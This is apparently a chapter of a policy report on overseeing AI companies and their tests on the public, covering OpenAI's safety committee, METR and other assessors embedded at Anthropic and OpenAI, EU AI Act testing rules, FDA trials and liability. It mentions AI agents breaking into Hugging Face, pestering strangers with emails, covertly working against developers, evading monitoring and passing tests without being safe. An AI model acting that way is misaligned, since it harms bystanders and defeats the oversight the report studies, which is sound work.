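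*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, says a company must decide what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it gets. A board might oversee releases, review the company's risk management or hear from whistleblowers, and it could be part of the company or a separate organization. Resources matter even when the board's decisions are binding, because a board without staff has to rely on what the company chooses to tell it.

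### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The most powerful current body is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety of major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit corporation and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. According to Delaware News (2025), the committee can oversee safety and security in the development and deployment of models. It can also require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A separate group of OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses risks but can only make recommendations,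 according to OpenAI (2025).

On safety questions, the for-profit's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticized the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions the two states obtained.

The committee's independence is more doubtful. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the for-profit's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The site also reports doubts about whether a few part-time directors have enough staff and resources to oversee the company.

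In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is sensible but hard to apply to the committee, which does most of its work in private.

The power to halt a release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents involved were still in testing. The committee could presumably have demanded better safeguards for the tests, but only if someone had told it what the agents were doing.

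### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company. He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving this access to a team from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The team's six members get company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

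Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but outside evaluators can see this information and tell the public what they conclude. It says evaluators should not own shares in the companies they evaluate. Anthropic works with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

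METR now has a stronger right to publish its reviews of Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, although METR made minor changes after hearing its comments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto under the new arrangement.

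But Anthropic can redact any non-public information. METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction can remove from a report. METR could share its main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had good reason to want to see it.

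A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic declined, citing commercial sensitivity. On December 4, the committee's chair asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something may not justify withholding it from Parliament. Anthropic can reply that each extra reader makes a leak more likely, but it has already shown the evidence to outsiders that, unlike the committee, it chose itself.

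METR has publicly criticized Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Among other objections to a staff survey that Anthropic relied on, METR said that the sample was too small and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had since appeared. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July.

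*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it has given METR. METR's published criticisms suggest that the ties have not silenced it, though they could still affect what it chooses to examine. The objection about revocable authority is harder to answer, since a bank, by comparison, cannot dismiss its supervisors.

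### Four assessors at OpenAI

A year earlier, OpenAI kept much tighter control over what its assessors could publish. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it reviewed and approved their publications in advance for confidentiality and accuracy. It offered to pay all the assessors, but never made payment depend on their results.

In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public. Such a delay is reasonable for findings that would show attackers how to break into a system, but harder to justify for findings that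 would only embarrass the company.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

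Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail:

- OpenAI approves the individual staff members, who will work on site for six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.
- The staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal only, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
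- OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.
- Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- The Safety and Security Committee gets the complete findings without redactions, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly.

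Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

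OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can also ask to talk to staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

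The restrictions on talking to employees may matter more than the redactions. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs that had not reached the leaders handling the July incident, and an outsider would most likely learn of such signs by talking to staff. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an employee worried about a manager's decision might well keep quiet.

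OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. They raised a related worry with the Safety and Security Committee, writing in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what they could share with outside experts. They say they followed the working norms of the time. This is their side of a dispute, but assessors depend on employees who feel free to talk to them.

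### How these bodies compare with a review board

The table compares the current bodies with an American university's review board on the five properties.

| | OpenAI's committee | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | University review board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose them and can vet their staff | The university |
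| What may it see? | Leaders' briefings and Transluce's full findings | Internal tools and data, much as an employee would | Agreed models, records and staff | The study plan and later reports |
| Does it act before release? | Yes | It can, but no release has to wait for it | They can, but no release has to wait for them | Yes, before the study starts |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes | No | No | Yes, it can reject the study |
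| Can it publish freely? | It works mostly in private | Yes, apart from redactions | Partly, with redactions and no results on internal-only models | It rarely publishes decisions |

Universities appoint their own review boards, so AI companies are not unusual in choosing who oversees them. The bigger difference is that a university's board works under federal rules, and the university cannot overrule its rejections. OpenAI's committee has a comparable power to block a release. The outside assessors have much better information than a review board, and the public learns more from them, but they cannot block a release.

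### Why assessors may suit AI better

A review board mainly reads a plan, and an AI model may change several times before the board's next scheduled review. Assessors inside a company can study the model while its developers are still working on it. They also know far more about AI than most review boards. A hospital's review board, for example, could not have carried out METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

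Outside assessors' work also does not depend on whether a test has human subjects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, without waiting for a model's release. This is the right stage to assess, since OpenAI's agents did their damage before release. But the assessment ended about two months before OpenAI's staff noticed the warning signs in May, so an occasional check does not guarantee that problems will be caught.

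Assessors can also improve a company's methods. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it tested how dangerous someone could make them with further training. It asked outside assessors to criticize the tests, changed the tests in response, and published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected others. This is OpenAI's own account, but outsiders can examine the decisions and reasons it published.

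Assessors have no agreed standard to check a company against. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that someone could verify, and a model may have learned to do well on the tests without being safe. A safety monitoring board can count deaths and compare them with a boundary fixed in advance. AI assessors have no similar measure, so a company could dismiss their veto as one group's opinion. But the law lets research review boards reject studies even though they have no formula for weighing risks and benefits either.

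### What a body without a veto cannot do

The ethics committee in Zurich advised the researchers to follow the forum's rules, but they went ahead without following them. An AI company could likewise disregard an assessor that can only advise.

A medical safety monitoring board also lacks a veto, but review boards can act on its warnings. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could do the same with Transluce's warnings, because it will receive the full findings and can halt a release. This arrangement is promising in principle, but most of the foundation's directors also help run the business that would lose money from a delay.

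At Anthropic, METR relies mainly on publicity. Publicity works best when readers can judge the evidence for themselves, which they could not do with METR's report in November. Publicity is also slow, because a company can release a model and sell it for months before anyone publishes a review.

Even an assessor with a veto might do little to protect bystanders. The work announced at OpenAI examines whether models deceive their developers, evade monitoring or misbehave in training. An agent that sent thousands of unwanted emails at its user's request could pass all these tests because it would be following instructions. If the project came within its remit, a review board would at least ask who would receive the emails and whether they had agreed to it.

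### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the strongest promise of restraint by an AI company in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. It committed to pause the training or release of more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that dropped these unilateral commitments.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not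 help anyone. Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a promise of more openness, including regular risk reports, which METR has since reviewed.

The argument about competitors is serious, and a pause by one company might well achieve little. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A commitment to stop is most valuable when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the most reason to reconsider. Anthropic could change the policy without an outside body's permission, whereas a university cannot exempt itself from the Common Rule on the grounds that the rule is burdensome and other universities are getting ahead.

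Companies still hold back voluntarily. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning after the incidents of 2026, but they can speed up again whenever they choose. OpenAI would find it harder to take away its committee's power to halt a release, because that power is one of the concessions it made so that two state attorneys general would let its restructuring proceed.

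## Laws and proposals for reviewing AI tests on the public

A law is harder to drop than a company's own promise. Two sets of rules already require companies to get permission before they test certain technologies on people. The European Union has new rules for testing some AI systems in the real world, and the FDA has had rules for medical device trials since 1980. Several scholars want similar rules for other AI systems. The main alternative is to let companies release AI systems without permission and hold them liable for any harm.

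### A real-world test under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. Its "high-risk" category includes systems meant for certain listed uses, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and policing, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. *Article 60* sets out how a company can test a high-risk system on people before putting it on the market.

Suppose a company has built an agent that reads job applications, emails candidates questions and ranks them. It wants to test the agent for three months with a real employer in France. Hiring is one of the listed uses, so Article 60 covers the test.

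The company must first write a testing plan that describes the test's aims, method, location and length, the people involved, and how the company will monitor the agent. It sends the plan to the French market surveillance authority, a regulator that polices products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the law treats the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. An overworked regulator could therefore let a risky test go ahead by not answering in time, whereas a researcher in the United States has to wait for a review board's answer, even if the board is slow.

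The company must also register the test in an EU database, have a legal presence in the EU, and sign an agreement with the employer about who is responsible for what. By default only the authorities can see the entry, so a person who gets a strange email from the agent can't look up the test.

Each candidate must then give informed consent. The EU AI Act's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024) requires the company to explain the test's nature, aims, duration, and any inconvenience. The company must also tell candidates that they can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason, how to get the agent's decisions reversed, and whom to contact. Candidates may feel that refusing would count against them, so the employer would need to have a person give equal consideration to those who refuse.

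This is stricter than the Common Rule, because no authority can waive consent on the grounds that the risk is minimal. The only exception is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would make the test impossible. In that case the test must have no negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards.

The test can last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The company can extend it by up to another six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and anyone who withdraws can have their data deleted at once.

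The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the agent's "predictions, recommendations or decisions". It could reverse a rejection if the employer kept the vacancy open. But if the agent emailed a candidate's current manager for a reference, it would reveal that she is looking for another job, and nobody could reverse that. The requirement seems designed for systems that judge people, whose output a human can ignore, rather than for agents that act.

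The company must report any serious incident to the authority, generally within 15 days, or within 10 if the incident may have caused a death. It must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test until it has, and it needs a procedure for recalling the system if it ends the test. The authority can inspect the company without warning and can also suspend or end the test.

The law gives little protection to a bystander like the manager who got the email. It defines a subject as a person "who participates in testing", and it is not clear that she did. If she counted as a subject, the company would need her consent before the agent wrote to her. A serious incident can involve anyone, but the term covers only grave harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

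Unlike the rules for review boards, Article 60 does not require that the risks be reasonable in relation to the benefits, or that a nonscientist or an outsider sit on the panel that decides. It leaves in place any ethics review that other laws require, so a university hospital in France might need approval from both a review board and the regulator, while a software company would usually need only the regulator's.

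### The rules as of December 2026

These testing rules began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. Article 60 originally covered only the listed uses, but a few weeks before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

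The amendment also added *Article 60a* to the EU AI Act, for AI in vehicles, aircraft, machinery and some other products. Each country can decide whether to allow real-world tests of such AI. If it does, it must require a testing plan agreed with an authority, informed consent and incident reports. The article omits the condition about reversing decisions, presumably because some actions, such as a car's turn, cannot be undone.

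The consent rule can't extend to everyone a test affects. A company testing a self-driving car can get consent from the passengers, but not from every pedestrian who crosses in front of the car. If pedestrians counted as subjects, the test would be illegal, so regulators will almost certainly treat them as bystanders and protect them through safety requirements instead. The same reasoning would apply to people an AI agent emails.

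The same law postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The first standards came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date.

The postponed rules include the article that classifies systems as high-risk, so until December 2027 the company with the hiring agent can probably sell it without meeting the requirements for high-risk systems. But if the company tested the agent first under Article 60, it would need approval from the authority and consent from every candidate. The company also has a reason to start selling by the deadline, because a system already on the market by then generally has to meet the requirements only after a significant change to its design. Agents change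 so often that this exemption may not last long.

From the same date, some organizations must assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. They must consider which groups the system is likely to affect, and these could include bystanders. The organization does the assessment itself and must notify the authority of the results, but does not need its approval. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until January 15, 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

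### Would a general-purpose agent be covered?

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the act's general definitions of AI systems and models are broad enough to cover agents, which have no separate category. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. An agent falls under Article 60 only if it is high-risk, which depends mostly on what its provider intends people to use it for.

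It is hard to settle whether an agent that can do almost any office work is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) takes into account everything the provider publishes about the system, including instructions, contracts and advertising. If this material presents the agent as suitable for many kinds of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the agent counts as high-risk. A ban on hiring decisions in the terms of service does not prevent that classification if the advertisements show the agent choosing between job candidates.

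On this reading, many agents now on sale would be high-risk, since companies often advertise them as able to do anything. But the guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form. A provider could also avoid the classification by clearly and consistently ruling out the listed uses. It would then need no authority's permission to test an agent that emails thousands of strangers about insurance or kitchen equipment.

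Article 60 also stops applying when a product goes on the market. If a company gives a new agent to 1 percent of its customers and they use it as a product, the law would probably treat it as already released, even if the company considers this a test. The act excludes research and testing before release from its scope, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, but the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

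Few of the cases in which agents bothered strangers would have needed approval. The Zurich team and AI Village were not preparing a product for a listed use, and neither was OpenAI when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Someone who uses an AI system for a purely personal, non-professional activity is not a "deployer" under the act and so does not have a deployer's duties, though a hobbyist who tells an agent to make money might have trouble showing that the activity is non-professional.

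The EU rule that does most for bystanders concerns disclosure rather than testing. Since August 2026, providers have generally had to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. This would help someone arguing with an AI that posed as a trauma counselor. It would not have helped Rob Pike, who already knew that an AI had written the thank-you note he received because the agent had signed it.

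Some providers may be unable to follow the high-risk rules even if they want to. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. It recommends that providers start with a complete inventory of what the agent does in the outside world, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. This inventory would be very useful to a review board even if the law did not require it.

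### Trials of risky medical devices

The FDA's device rules work more like the system some people want for AI. They divide experimental devices by the risk to trial participants. A "significant risk" device could seriously harm a participant's health, safety or welfare. Many implants and life-sustaining devices are in this group. A company needs approval from both the FDA and a review board before it tests such a device.

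A company needs a review board's approval to run a trial of a risky device. The FDA also has 30 days to object, and if it doesn't, the approved trial can go ahead. For less risky devices, the board's approval is enough. The company proposes which group its device belongs in, but the board can disagree. If it does, the company must tell the FDA.

During a medical device trial, a company needs approval for any change to the device that affects safety or the trial's scientific value, and must notify the FDA of smaller changes within five working days. A similar rule could work for AI agents, with approval required to replace the model but not to fix a typo in a menu.

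If a device causes an unexpected serious problem in a trial, the investigator has 10 working days to tell the company and the review board. The company then has 10 working days to investigate and report to the FDA, all the review boards and the other investigators. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must stop the affected part of the trial within five working days of that finding, and no later than 15 working days after first hearing of the problem. It can't restart a trial of a significant-risk device without permission from the FDA and the board. In the EU, a company that suspends an AI test can resume it once it has dealt with the problem, unless the authority intervenes.

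A company testing an experimental device may not advertise it as safe or effective, prolong the trial unnecessarily, or charge more than it needs to recover its costs. These rules keep companies from presenting ordinary sales as a trial. AI companies, by contrast, often sell products labeled "preview" or "beta", which lets them earn money while warning customers that the product may not work.

Like the other rules, the device rules cover only risks to the subjects of the trial. This seldom matters for devices, since a pacemaker rarely harms anyone except the patient, but it would matter a great deal for an agent, which could also harm people outside the trial.

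### Calo's boards for consumer experiments

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed review boards for companies in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), the year before Facebook's emotion experiment became public. He worried that companies knew enough about customers to find and exploit their weaknesses. Under his proposal, a company that studied its customers would set up a small board of people with different kinds of training, who would check projects against agreed ethical principles before they went ahead.

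Calo called his idea of a company review board a thought experiment and reported no trial of one. He compared a psychologist, who usually needs permission to ask fifty students some questions, with a company that has data on millions of people and a financial reason to manipulate them, yet needs no permission. That is a good argument for changing who needs permission, but it doesn't show that a company's board would protect anyone.

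In 2015, the White House included a version of the idea in a draft privacy bill, which Congress never passed. The draft would have let companies analyze personal data in ways that customers would not expect, if a review board approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervised the work. The board would have had to find that the usual notice and choice were impractical, that the analysis would probably bring substantial benefits to more than just the company, and that these benefits outweighed the remaining risks. Companies would have wanted the board's approval because it would have made otherwise doubtful projects legal.

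FTC approval of the boards would have partly addressed the objection that a company would pick its own reviewers, as Facebook did for its internal panel.

The number of tests is also a problem. Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke wrote in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017) that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook each ran more than 10,000 online experiments a year, or about 40 every working day. A committee could not discuss them all, so it would have to exempt most of them by category, as the Common Rule does, and someone at the company would have to decide which tests qualified.

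Michelle Meyer, the bioethicist who defended Facebook's experiment, objects that a company has a reason to skip testing a change if it needs approval to test it on some customers but not to impose it on all of them. People's intuitions encourage this double standard. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues found that people often disapproved of an experiment comparing two policies even when they had no objection to applying either one to everybody (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, 2019).

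If a rule required review only for experiments, an AI company might release an agent to everyone at once instead of starting with 1 percent of users, exposing more people to its faults. A sensible rule would therefore have to cover large releases as well as experiments, and be less strict for small releases.

### Stanford's condition on research grants

Stanford University has tried a different kind of review, the Ethics and Society Review, on real projects. Researchers who apply for certain AI grants must write a short statement on how their project could harm society or particular groups, and what they will do about it. A panel of faculty from different fields reads the statement, discusses it with the researchers and can ask for changes. The university releases the money only after the researchers complete the process.

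The panel can therefore consider the long-range effects that the Common Rule excludes from a review board's decision. It can also step in early, because researchers apply for money before they start the work, when they have little reason to defend a particular design.

Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues reported on the panel's first year in *Ethics and society review* (2021). The panel reviewed 41 proposals. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people a project would affect, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who responded to a survey, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

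These numbers are encouraging for a new committee, given how much researchers usually complain about review. But the people reporting them had designed the program, and the respondents were colleagues who had just received, or hoped to receive, money from it. Nobody compared the projects with similar unreviewed ones. The survey also can't show whether the changes prevented any harm, which may take years to appear and would be hard to trace to one research grant.

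The main objection to making grants conditional on review is that the condition reaches only people who need the grant. Bernstein and colleagues gave up the force of law for a requirement that a university can set up sooner, without waiting for Congress. A company that pays for its own research has no funder to satisfy. Its investors could impose a similar condition, but they would be asking the company to slow down work they hope to profit from.

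### Approval before release

Some people want governments to approve the most advanced AI models before release, much as the FDA approves drugs. A developer could not sell its model until it had convinced a regulator that the model was safe. In *Safe before sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop recommended putting the burden of proof on developers, checking models at several points in a model's life, and giving the regulator the power to demand the evidence it needed.

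The best evidence for this approach comes from drug regulation. Thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, doubted its safety and refused to approve it, and the United States had about 17 cases. Because other countries had allowed the drug, people could see what her refusal had prevented, which is rarely possible with a review board's decisions.

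In the United States, the manufacturer of thalidomide had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who passed them to about 20,000 patients in a loosely organized trial. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules for drug trials as well as for approval, and required researchers to get consent in most cases. A law that controlled only the sale of AI agents would likewise leave trials unregulated, and would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

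Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments, and whether it gets a license depends at least partly on the results. They find that advanced AI fits this system badly in several ways.

AI agents would be hard to approve the way regulators approve drugs, partly because the product is hard to define. A pill has the same ingredients in every pharmacy, but the same model can be used for tutoring or theft, depending on the tools and instructions an operator gives it. Many organizations also share the work of building agents, so a regulator that approved a model would know little about the agents other people built with it.

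Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms from AI agents. A statistician can estimate how many patients in a drug trial will have heart attacks, but has no comparable way to estimate how many agents will attack another company. Agents can also harm people who never used them, whereas a drug mostly endangers the patient who takes it, and that patient can read the warnings on the label.

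Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work, but they think governments should first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. This is reasonable, although the FDA did not begin with good tests either. It developed many of its standards after it could refuse approval, when companies had a strong reason to produce the evidence.

A regulator would also need far more staff than the government now employs to oversee review boards. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine high-risk industries in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). They recommend that public bodies carry out the most sensitive assessments of advanced AI themselves, and estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of people for this work.

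Review would also delay releases. The FDA's standard target for reviewing a new type of drug is about a year from application to decision. AI companies release new models several times a year, so a review that slow would keep each model off the market until it was out of date. Regulators could go faster by approving a company's safety procedures rather than each model, but they would then have to trust the company to notice when a new model needed different procedures.

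### Boards that set precedents

*A Review-Based Regulatory Framework for AI* (2026), by Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas, deals most directly with people like the manager who got the unwanted email. Llopis and colleagues want to apply the review board's method to AI in general, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026). They argue that the Belmont principles don't fit AI in their current form, because the people AI affects are often not research subjects.

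To remedy this, they propose a category parallel to the human subject, called the object of research. It covers the communities that an AI system affects, including its users, "third parties acted upon" and populations affected by large-scale use. A board that used this definition would have to consider the manager and the strangers who received AI Village's emails, whether or not anyone was collecting information about them. It would also protect the receptionist in the hotel example.

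The EU lists high-risk uses in law, and the Commission reviews the list every year. In the second part of the framework, Llopis and colleagues would keep the EU's risk levels but let expert boards place systems in them case by case, so the classification could change as fast as the technology. Earlier decisions would guide later ones. If one board classed an agent allowed to contact strangers as high-risk, the next board would start from that decision.

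Their evidence is mainly historical, with a worked case study showing how the framework would operate. They argue that review boards successfully handled unforeseen technologies, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. That is partly true, since researchers have run many CRISPR trials under the existing rules. But boards can still fail to stop someone determined to avoid them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created gene-edited babies, and Chinese investigators later found that he had forged his ethics approval.

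To follow precedent, boards would also have to publish their decisions and reasons, which they seldom do now. The boards that disagreed about the blood pressure study were not required to know what the others had decided. Published precedents would probably make boards more consistent, but every board could then repeat a bad early decision. Companies and the people affected would therefore need a way to appeal.

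The wider definition also has a drawback. It identifies whom a board should consider but gives the board no way to find those people or ask them anything. If "populations affected by systemic deployments" includes everyone who might get an email or lose a job, nearly every AI product would need review, and boards would have to guess at distant effects on society. The framework would be easier to apply if it began with the people an agent acts on directly, who are fewer and whose complaints are more specific.

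### Experiments on the AI itself

Another idea is to review experiments that might harm the AI itself. Researchers often deceive models, change their internal states or put them in situations that would distress a person, and nobody knows whether a model can suffer. A board could ask researchers to avoid needless harm, watch for signs of distress and explain the deception afterwards. Requiring consent is harder, because a model could refuse the tests that would expose what it is hiding. One possible compromise is to let a model refuse a small share of experiments, perhaps 1 percent. Supporters also hope that treating models honestly now would make future AI systems more willing to cooperate with people. This review could exist alongside the others, but it would not protect the people an agent contacts.

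### Enforcement after the harm

Governments can also wait to act until something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on that claim. What OpenAI's staff saw in May and early July will probably matter, because it is harder to call a danger unforeseeable once employees have noticed signs of it.

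The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations. It has subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

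The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test suits agents quite well, because a bystander can hardly avoid an email she doesn't know is coming, and the FTC doesn't have to wait for the injury to happen. But the FTC has to show that the injury is substantial, and annoyance usually isn't.

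Uuk reports that the European Commission has asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. Several organizations and members of the European Parliament want the Commission to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

Enforcement has large advantages over prior review. It does not depend on whether a test is research or has human subjects, so California could sue OpenAI over a test that was probably outside any review board's authority. Courts and regulators can force a company to hand over internal messages that it would not show a board it had invited in. They can deal with harms nobody predicted, and they don't delay the many releases that hurt no one. A successful lawsuit can also compensate victims, which no review board can do.

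In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist and law professor Steven Shavell explains when liability is enough. Liability works well when the company knows more than the regulator about the risks and how to reduce them. It is also usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts become involved only after someone has been hurt. But it works badly when the company could cause more damage than it can pay for, or is likely to escape a lawsuit.

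AI companies know much more about their models than regulators do, which is a strong argument for liability. But a company is likely to escape a lawsuit when its agent does a little harm to each of many people. Suppose an agent's careless emails cost 10,000 people $50 each in wasted work, for a total of $500,000. If one victim in a hundred sues and wins, the company pays $5,000, so it would lose money by spending $50,000 on a filter that would have prevented all the harm.

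Courts can in principle correct this by awarding extra damages. In this example they would have to multiply the award by 100, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual loss. A class action could combine the victims' claims, and a state or the FTC can act without waiting for each victim to sue. All of these require someone to find out whose agent caused the harm, which bystanders often can't do.

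An agent released by a hobbyist with $2,000 in the bank might do a million dollars' worth of damage. Nobody could collect that much from her, so the threat of a lawsuit gives her far too little reason to be careful. OpenAI can pay for much more, but not for every disaster its own staff worry about.

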